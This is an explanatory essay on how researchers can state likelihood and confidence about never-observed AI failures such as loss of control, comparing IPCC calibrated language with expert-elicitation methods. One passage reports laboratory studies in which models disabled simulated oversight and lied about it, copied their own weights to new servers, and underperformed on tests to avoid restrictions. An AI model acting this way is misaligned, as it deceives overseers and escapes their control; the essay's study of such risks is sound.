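# Communicating confidence about AI failure modes that have never been observed

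## Likelihood, confidence and failures that have never been seen

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns failure modes (specific ways an AI system could go wrong) that nobody has yet observed. The gravest is a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers who think it possible have to describe it to a minister drafting a law, a company board about to release a model, or the public. An engineer who warns about a bridge can cite bridges that fell, but these researchers have to explain how worried to be based on theory, laboratory tests and the opinions of colleagues.

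Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" because researchers must show that something will not happen. They cannot ethically collect the missing record of failures by testing a system until it fails if that failure could ruin a civilisation. Commercial aviation has a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie argues that alignment cannot use such a figure because it lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failures and stable conditions that make the figure meaningful.

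### Two coins

A warning about a failure that has never been observed conveys both a likelihood and a level of confidence, even if its author doesn't intend it to. Likelihood is the probability that a defined event happens in a defined period under stated conditions. Confidence is how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a judgement, which may itself be about likelihood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to show the difference between likelihood and confidence. Someone has watched a fair coin land a hundred times, with heads on about half the throws, and gives heads a 50 per cent chance on the next throw. The same person also gives heads a 50 per cent chance on a second coin, which has an unknown bias and has never been thrown, because they have no reason to favour either face. This second estimate is based on almost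 no evidence.

New evidence changes the two estimates by different amounts. Suppose the person begins by treating every possible bias as equally probable. After *n* throws with *h* heads, the probability of heads on the next throw is then (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. One head raises the probability for the unknown coin from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin that has landed heads fifty times in a hundred throws, one more head raises it only from 51/102 to 52/103, or about 50.5 per cent. A minister told only "50 per cent" cannot tell whether more throws would be a waste of money, as with the well-tested coin, or whether three or four might change the decision, as with the unknown one.

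Confidence can also be high when likelihood is low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives an example in the *Technical Summary* of one of its assessments (Solomon, Qin and colleagues, 2007). The probability of rolling a die twice and getting a six both times is 1/36, just under 3 per cent, and nobody doubts that figure. Alignment researchers can rarely be so confident in their estimates, whether high or low, because they usually have little data to support them.

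Readers who confuse likelihood with confidence can make two kinds of mistake. Some read "the evidence is weak" and conclude that the event is improbable. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They specified that the phrase describes the evidence and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Other readers see "5 per cent" and assume that the figure was based on measurement.

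### Credence, calibration and ignorance

A probability for an event with no record cannot be a simple frequency, since there is nothing to count. It is a credence: a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. Roughly, someone with a credence of 5 per cent would think five pence a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens. (A ticket on the loss of human control might be hard to cash, but the idea carries over.)

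The usual test of credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, rain should fall on about thirty of them. The test needs many forecasts, and a single unprecedented failure supplies only one. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of losing control by the end of 2030 at 1 per cent, a colleague puts it at 10 per cent, and it doesn't happen. The researcher gave that outcome a probability of 99 per cent and the colleague 90 per cent, so the outcome favours the researcher's estimate by a factor of only 1.1, which is too little to show whose estimate was better.

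Uncertainty can come from randomness in the thing itself, as with a roulette wheel, or from lack of knowledge. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and further study can in principle reduce it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. No randomness remains, because the coin already shows one face, but a person who has not looked still puts the probability of heads at one half.

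We can be uncertain about more than which side a coin will land on. The probability of heads may not be exactly one half, since a coin that starts heads up lands heads up about 51 per cent of the time. If the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, in which case the model of a fair toss is wrong. Van der Bles and colleagues call doubt about the fact or the number direct uncertainty, and doubt about the underlying knowledge indirect uncertainty. Indirect uncertainty corresponds closely to a lack of confidence.

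Much of the uncertainty about unseen AI failures exists because nobody knows whether today's understanding of how AI systems behave will apply to the systems of 2030. Experts' numerical estimates seem to reflect this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated the risk from AI-assisted ransomware at three levels of AI capability, the highest of which nobody had yet observed. Their estimates became more heavy-tailed as capability rose, with more of the probability on extreme values. Estimates from language models playing the part of experts showed no clear pattern of this kind.

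### What "never observed" covers

The International AI Safety Report is a review of AI risks to which more than 100 experts contributed. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system, meaning a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, is operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report concentrates on the active form, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. It distinguishes this from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

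The active form of loss of control would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". That judgement may not hold for later systems, and the evidence also ages quickly. Later in 2026, Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025 and noted that these were already a generation behind the leading ones.

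Yet researchers have observed parts of the failure. When they gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In the same laboratory study, a model took what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and copied them to new servers. Other models scored below their usual level on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

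"Never observed" has to mean that a failure has not been recorded in the full form the claim describes, even if parts of it have appeared in tests or incidents. Saying only "this has never happened" leaves out the laboratory results, while saying "we are already seeing it" presents part of the failure as the whole. How strongly those parts support the full claim is a separate and difficult question.

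### From a worry to a claim

Definitions of "loss of control" describe several different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of them. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report's definition comes close to implying it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions. Read literally, the bill's definition has already been met, since current systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what their users intend. The probability of "loss of control" is therefore about 100 per cent under that definition, but sharply disputed under another.

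A running example makes it easier to see what a speaker has to pin down:

> By the end of 2030, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The event follows the active form of the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. A stray copy of a model that an administrator could delete in an afternoon does not count, because regaining control would be easy.

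The threshold is less precise, because two careful readers could put "extremely costly" at very different levels. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. They call minor, easily contained events "deviation", events that do great damage but can still be contained "bounded" loss of control, and permanent, maximally severe events, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control. The running example covers the strict cases and the most damaging of the bounded ones, and anybody who attaches a number to it should say where the line falls. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers. Its examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. Those thresholds are arbitrary,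 but they make clear what the experts were estimating.

The estimated probability of a failure can depend more on the period it covers than on arguments about AI. If a failure has a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, counted from the end of 2026, the chance that it will have occurred is about 4 per cent by the end of 2030 and about 21 per cent by the end of 2050.

Likelihood estimates also depend on the conditions they assume, most obviously which safeguards are in place. The Delphi experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. When they assumed pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent.

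The pace of progress is easier to overlook. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. An overall probability is an average over those paths, each weighted by how probable the speaker thinks it is:

P(loss) = Σ P(path) × P(loss | path)

The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Progress to 2030 | Chance of loss of control on this path | Weight given by researcher A | Weight given by researcher B |
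|---|---|---|---|
| Slows or plateaus | 0.1% | 30% | 35% |
| Continues at current rates | 1% | 50% | 60% |
| Accelerates dramatically | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| **Overall probability** | | **2.5%** | **1.1%** |

A and B agree about how dangerous AI would be on each path but disagree about how fast it will improve. An audience that hears only "2.5 per cent" and "1.1 per cent" will misunderstand what they disagree about. Unless a speaker says otherwise, the running example covers all three paths, weighted in this way, and assumes that safeguards keep developing roughly as they are now.

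### Who is speaking

A researcher giving a personal view is reporting a credence. Readers need to know that it is one person's view, what it is based on, what would change it, and whether colleagues with the same evidence hold very different views.

Averaging an expert panel's credences can hide how much the experts disagree. Ten people who all say 5 per cent have the same mean as nine who say zero and one who says 50. Readers therefore need the spread of answers, the exact question, and an account of how the organisers chose the experts. They also need some idea of what the experts had been hearing about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overweight a recent, high-profile failure or a heavily discussed theoretical risk, and few theoretical risks are discussed more than this one.

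A developer reporting on its own model knows things that outsiders do not, including what data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but it also has a product to sell. Its claim is usually narrower than the running example because it concerns one model in certain uses. Even a sound assurance about that model is little evidence about every AI system in the world up to 2030. Readers need to know which version the developer tested, what the tests could have detected, and whether anyone outside the company checked. Outside checking looks rare in alignment research generally. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found that nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk and none had independent verification of the central claim, though such a small sample with a single coder can give only a rough indication.

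Someone else will probably shorten a statement when repeating it, whoever made it. Van der Bles and colleagues cite the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found that the public version omitted or blurred expressions of uncertainty from the original intelligence assessments. A caveat three paragraphs below the headline claim is easy to drop, which is one reason the form of a statement matters as well as its content.

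There are four main positions on how to communicate confidence about failures that have never been observed. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales of defined words that climate assessors use, one for likelihood and one for confidence. Advocates of structured expert elicitation want a number and a documented account of how the experts arrived at it. Others, including Uuk and colleagues, grade the evidence and give no probability. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can instead argue that the risk is below a stated limit.

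## The case for two scales of defined words, as the IPCC uses

Hundreds of scientists write each IPCC assessment. The panel's 195 member governments then approve its summary line by line, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two of its workshops. If each author used "likely" differently, a reader could not tell whether a "likely" change in rainfall and a "likely" fall in crop yields were about equally probable. The IPCC therefore defines a small set of words in advance and asks all its authors to use them.

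One reason to define the words is that people otherwise use them loosely. The IPCC (2005) warned that people may interpret "probable" or "likely" very differently unless a scale comes with the words. Reporting on the meeting that led to its 2010 guidance note, the IPCC (2010) added that common terms can have different meanings in different disciplines and languages. AI safety also mixes disciplines. A machine-learning researcher, a security engineer and a lawyer may all call a failure "unlikely" with quite different probabilities in mind, and a minister who hears the word from all three has no way of knowing that they differ.

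Defined words also let readers follow a judgement from one report to the next. In 1996 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, which left readers to guess how sure it was. In 2007 it wrote that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was "very likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity, and it defined "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent.

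### From evidence to a likelihood term

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Theory, an understanding of mechanisms and expert judgement all count as evidence alongside data and models, so authors can rate the evidence even for a failure that has never been observed. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work give consistent results.

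Authors then rate agreement across the whole scientific community as low, medium or high. Their own team may not be representative of that community. Consistent evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, since twenty laboratory studies could give the same result and still leave experts unconvinced if the studies shared a design flaw. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts.

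Authors then combine evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could choose different levels from the same pair of ratings. The levels have no numerical meaning, so "high confidence" does not stand for 80 per cent or any other probability. Authors should use "low" and "very low" only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting those findings.

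The ratings of evidence and agreement limit what authors may report. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a confidence level or a probability. When only one of these conditions holds, they do the same where possible and otherwise report the ratings themselves, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings.

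Authors add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability, which may come from statistics, models or the views of experts. These are the terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
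| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely" are additional terms for occasional use. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 0.5 per cent counts as both "exceptionally unlikely" and "unlikely". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy because hardly anyone can tell a 65 per cent chance from a 67 per cent one. When authors have enough information to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, or a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of the words.

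They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase would suit the well-tested coin but not the unknown one.

A likelihood term should normally come with high or very high confidence, and authors can then omit the confidence level. A reader who sees "very unlikely" alone in an IPCC report can therefore infer that its authors think the evidence is good. (Whether authors can keep the two scales apart is disputed.) For every key finding, authors must also write a "traceable account", which describes the evidence, the extent of agreement and how they used these to reach their judgement. A reader who doubts a "medium confidence" can look there for the reasons.

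### How precisely authors may state a finding

Authors often know something about a quantity without knowing its probability distribution. The 2010 note lists the kinds of statements they can make in such cases, from least to most precise.

| What authors can determine | What they may report |
|---|---|
| Not even the direction of a change, or the processes behind it are poorly known or cannot be measured | Ratings of evidence and agreement, without a confidence level, plus the factors that govern the outcome |
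| The direction but not the size | A confidence level where possible, otherwise the ratings |
| The order of magnitude | A confidence level where possible, otherwise the ratings, plus the assumptions |
| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range where possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood term or a number, with high or very high confidence |
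| A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph or percentiles, with high or very high confidence |

Evidence may support a likelihood for some parts of a quantity's range but not others. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the IPCC judged that it was likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C and very unlikely to be below 1.5°C. The IPCC lacked the evidence to assign a likelihood to values above 4.5°C, the most dangerous part of the range, and said so openly, writing only that it could not exclude substantially higher values.

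When one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. They may be sure that a certain amount of sea-level rise would flood a city while having little idea whether the sea will rise that much. Mastrandrea and colleagues think separate ratings are especially useful when the consequence is severe and fairly certain to follow if its cause occurs. Much of the writing on AI risk is confident about what would follow from an event but very uncertain whether the event will happen.

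### How the guidance changed, and whether it still applies

The IPCC took three attempts to arrive at its two scales. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, with a numerical confidence scale and a separate set of words for evidence and agreement. Two of the three working groups adopted it. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC, each chapter's authors interpreted the guidance for themselves, which did little to help readers.

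The 2005 note distinguished confidence from likelihood more clearly but still defined both with numbers. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "likely" meant a probability above 66 per cent, so readers could reasonably take them for two versions of one scale. The working groups also used the terms differently. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, which compares the 2005 and 2010 notes, records that the physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on climate impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement.

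In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC. It recommended that IPCC authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes, and that they give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. The IPCC's 2010 note removed the numbers from the confidence scale and based every key finding on evidence and agreement. Without a definition, "loss of control" is an ill-defined outcome of the kind the review described.

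The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its sixth assessment. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), pointed out that the framework had not changed in a decade, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. The seventh assessment is under way, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of its physical-science volume for August to October. The guidance seems to be the same, since the IPCC still cited the 2010 note as the source of its confidence statements in its February 2026 workshop briefing. However, the panel has not formally endorsed the briefing, and one aim of the workshops was to find ways to strengthen uncertainty assessment, so the guidance may change.

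*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) argues that the IPCC's framework is hard to apply and often produces confidence statements that rest on expert judgement, with no transparent process that others could repeat. It calls for assessments of climate policies to be based on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a stated method. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, is a co-author. The criticism would apply more strongly to AI failures, because a systematic review would have far fewer studies to collect.

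Fixed words also create political problems. *Uncertainty* recounts that at the 2021 meeting to approve a summary of the sixth assessment, Saudi Arabia's delegation opposed the word "dominant", arguing that it was not in the IPCC's calibrated language. The delegation's many interventions of this kind slowed the proceedings. An AI panel could expect similar objections if its summary needed the approval of governments with large AI companies. The same chapter notes that the specialised style puts off the wider audience the IPCC hopes to reach, which is a drawback in a system meant to help non-specialists.

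### A proposal for AI safety

One AI safety researcher has proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in position papers and other public writing. The researcher argues that AI safety now resembles climate science, where controversy comes from a mixture of real scientific disagreement, honest confusion and bad faith. Scientists who disagree can argue in numbers, and people arguing in bad faith will not care about definitions. The researcher offers no data but suspects that most lay people who disagree are honestly confused, and clearer words might help them.

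Researchers already use words such as "likely" in public, so under the proposal they would only have to use them consistently. The argument for the IPCC's terms over a new set is that they have been used for some thirty years in a hostile field, and the IPCC has refined them where they proved unclear. They are also an obvious choice, so people can agree on them more quickly.

The researcher still prefers a numerical range in many cases. A reviewer of the proposal suggested giving both, with the number in brackets straight after the word. For example, it is "likely (75%)" that two fair coins will show fewer than two heads. Readers then don't have to look up a table of definitions, and they can see that the author had a definite probability in mind. Experiments on readers could measure how much the brackets help.

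The researcher's main worry about the IPCC's scale is that it has too few words for extreme probabilities, which AI safety sometimes needs to describe. A risk of 1 in 110 and a risk of 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the larger is about 9,000 times the smaller. If the failure would kill millions of people, that difference could decide whether a government should tolerate the risk. The proposal's tentative answer is to use numbers for such risks. That seems right, but it means the words are least useful for some of the failures that most worry alignment researchers.

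The scale can also hide disagreement above 1 per cent. The two imaginary researchers whose overall probabilities of losing control were 2.5 and 1.1 per cent would both write "extremely unlikely (0–5%)". They could put their own figures in the brackets, but then readers would get most of the information from the figures.

More seriously, the proposal borrows the likelihood scale without the procedure that comes before it. IPCC authors must first rate the evidence and agreement, and those ratings may rule out using a likelihood term. Someone who takes only the scale can call anything "unlikely", and readers who know the IPCC's conventions may take the word to imply high confidence.

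### The running example in IPCC form

Suppose a panel of alignment researchers wants to report on the running example, a loss of control over AI systems by the end of 2030. The ratings are illustrative, and another panel could defend different ones.

The panel has theoretical arguments, expert surveys and laboratory studies that cover only parts of the failure, so it rates the evidence as limited. Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether the parts add up to a serious risk of the whole failure, so the panel rates agreement as low.

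Under the 2010 note, the procedure stops there. The panel can assign no confidence level and no likelihood term, and its sentence reads:

> AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control by the end of 2030, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain (limited evidence, low agreement).

The sentence describes the evidence accurately, but its only indication of probability is "could", which has no fixed meaning on either scale. One minister may take it to mean a one-in-ten chance and another a one-in-a-million chance.

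A likelihood term would need far better support. If experts broadly agreed on the reasons for a figure of about 2.5 per cent, and the evidence behind it were robust, the panel could write:

> It is extremely unlikely (0–5%) that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating such a probability from both sides, because people react more negatively to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The panel might therefore add that this is extremely likely (95–100%) not to happen. Using either wording today would suggest a level of confidence the panel doesn't have. IPCC authors have some room to give a likelihood with lower confidence if they also state the confidence level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low,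 though, the note provides only for reporting those ratings.

The panel can say more if it splits the claim into parts and rates each one:

> In laboratory tests, some AI models have disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal at all costs (high confidence). Faster progress in AI would raise the probability of a loss of control by the end of 2030 (medium confidence). AI systems could be operating outside anyone's control by then, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain (limited evidence, low agreement).

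The middle sentence uses the rung of the ladder where authors know the direction of an effect but not its size. The passage is more useful than the single sentence, but its more serious claims have weaker labels, so a hurried reader may remember "high confidence" and attach it to the wrong claim.

The panel also has to explain what determines the outcome and what to watch for. A minister could then ask for regular tests of AI systems' capabilities and propensities, and make rules about where companies may deploy them, without having an overall probability of loss of control.

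Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with large or irreversible effects, in numbers when possible and in words otherwise. Leaving the claim out because it is so uncertain would go against this guidance. The IPCC has sometimes found such outcomes hard to report, as its treatment of collapsing ice sheets shows.

A defender of the procedure would say that it has worked as intended, since a panel that cannot support a probability should not publish one. But the minister still has to decide what to do, and will probably act on a rough private guess that may be worse than the panel's. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest formal elicitation, a structured method of asking experts for their probabilities, as one way to organise such judgements. The resulting figure would still need high or very high confidence before a panel could report it in the usual way, and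 better interviewing cannot supply missing evidence. Advocates of elicitation would publish the figure anyway, with a full account of where it came from.

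## The case for stating a number and showing how experts reached it

Suppose that a £100 million programme to keep AI systems under control would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £50 billion. On expected cost alone, the programme is worth funding if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.4 per cent, since half of 0.4 per cent of £50 billion is £100 million. A minister who rejects the programme because the disaster is "unlikely" is acting as if the chance were lower than that, but hasn't stated a figure that others can check.

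Advocates of expert elicitation accept that a numerical estimate will be rough when the failure has never been observed, but they argue that a vague word is at least as rough and harder to correct.

### What people can do with a number

People can combine numerical probabilities. The IPCC's scale defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10 per cent. Suppose an AI system could fail in ten independent ways, and an assessor calls each one very unlikely. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 65 per cent. The assessor's wording is correct in both cases, but readers could not tell from it whether the system will probably fail.

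Numbers also help people decide where to put their effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians should work on AI safety even if they can do only a little. He says that if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.9. If it falls by a thousandth of its value, from 10 per cent to 9.99, the figure is about 800,000. Readers can notice this ambiguity and ask about it, which would be hard if Gowers had written "a small reduction in risk".

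Forecasters can score their accuracy only if they state probabilities rather than use phrases such as "a real possibility". One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

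The same goes for models of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a number. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold, and yearly estimates barely change, its builders know they should review it. Murray and most of the other contributors work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how to measure and manage AI risk. Murray and colleagues also point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what an AI model can do, not for how much risk it creates. A regulator who wants to limit the risk itself needs somebody to estimate it.

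### Questioning the experts

In structured expert elicitation, a facilitator defines the question precisely, gives all the experts the same background evidence, and usually collects their answers privately before they hear each other's. The main methods differ in what happens next.

The oldest of these methods is Delphi. Khan and Prithula, in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, trace it to the early 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wanted forecasts for military planning and had little data. The experts fill in a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then back down without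 embarrassment.

*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, objects that Delphi seeks to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement. That criticism seems too harsh for Delphi studies that report how far the experts still disagree. But experts who see the group's average may move towards it without learning anything, and their final answers will then make the group look more certain than it is.

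*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions for IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified form of Delphi. Experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers as a group and make a second private estimate, and the facilitator aggregates these second estimates. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and misunderstandings, so the experts don't have to agree.

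Experts using IDEA give four answers to each question: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence by making them consider how they might be wrong in both directions. Analysts then rescale everyone's range to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 4 per cent and they are 60 per cent confident in a range of 2 to 10 per cent, an analyst who wants 90 per cent ranges multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The range becomes 1 to 13 per cent.

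Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on questions about managing natural resources. Pooled judgements almost always did better than individual ones, and rounds of feedback helped remove ambiguity in the wording and improved the estimates further. Removing ambiguity matters for estimates about "loss of control" because the term has several competing definitions.

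The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, relies more on discussion. Experts privately write down their judgements, usually as a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's judgements and shows the distributions to the group. After a discussion, the facilitator asks the experts to agree on one distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them, even if it doesn't match what each of them believes. The group's reasoning is then on record along with its answer, but a weak facilitator may let the most forceful expert decide what the impartial observer would believe.

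### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method called the classical model, which relies less on conversation among experts and more on testing them. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. For each quantity, they typically give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Analysts then give more weight to the experts who did better on the seed questions.

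*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for example, needed estimates of future food prices, so its facilitator wrote seed questions about past price changes. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the answer to an ideal seed question is unknown when experts are asked but becomes known later. The experts can't look up the answer, and good experts should give ranges that contain it most of the time.

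Each expert gets two scores. The calibration score measures whether the true values fall where they should. If an expert's percentiles are sound, about 5 per cent of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between there and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 per cent above it. Write these expected shares as *p*ᵢ and the actual shares as *s*ᵢ. The discrepancy is

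I = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

For *N* seed questions, analysts compare 2*N*I to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the expert's percentiles are sound, so a score near zero suggests poor calibration.

Experts get a higher information score for more concentrated distributions, because a range of 0 to 100 per cent is useless even though it always contains the true percentage. Analysts weight each expert by the product of their calibration and information scores, but give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast perform as well as possible. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, which defends a study of sea-level rise, stresses that the weights in that study came from these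 scores and not from the experts' ratings of their own expertise.

The example below uses three experts, ten seed questions and a calibration cut-off of 0.05. The answers, information scores and cut-off are invented.

| Expert | True values in the four bands, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimated chance of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 82% | 2% |
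| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 18% | 5% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% | 20% |

With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 9 per cent. With performance weights, it is 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 5, or about 2.5 per cent. (The full model combines whole distributions, but single probabilities make the arithmetic shorter.) Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but missed the true value six times out of ten, and so gets no weight. Even without the cut-off, the narrow ranges would not have made up for C's poor calibration. As *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains, large changes in an expert's percentiles alter the information score only modestly, whereas calibration scores here differ by a factor of more than 300.

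Performance weighting can raise the combined estimate as well as lower it. If A had said 20 per cent and C had said 2, the equally weighted answer would still be 9 per cent, but the performance-weighted one would be about 17 per cent.

For AI, the seed questions might be about how the next leading model will score on a particular test, or how many incidents a public database will record next quarter. An expert could answer these well and still have no special insight into a loss of control in 2030. This is a weakness of the method for unseen failures. Weighting all experts equally avoids it, but only because that approach doesn't test the experts at all.

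### Splitting the failure into steps

Experts may find it easier to judge parts of a failure than the whole. If a failure requires several things to happen, its probability is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(failure) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × …

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the best-known example in AI safety, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

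| Premise, in brief | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
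| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Readers can also revise the estimate one step at a time. A reader who now gives the first premise 98 per cent because of AI progress since 2021, but accepts the other figures, gets nearly 8 per cent. If a reader thinks that companies would never deploy such systems, they can see which row they disagree with.

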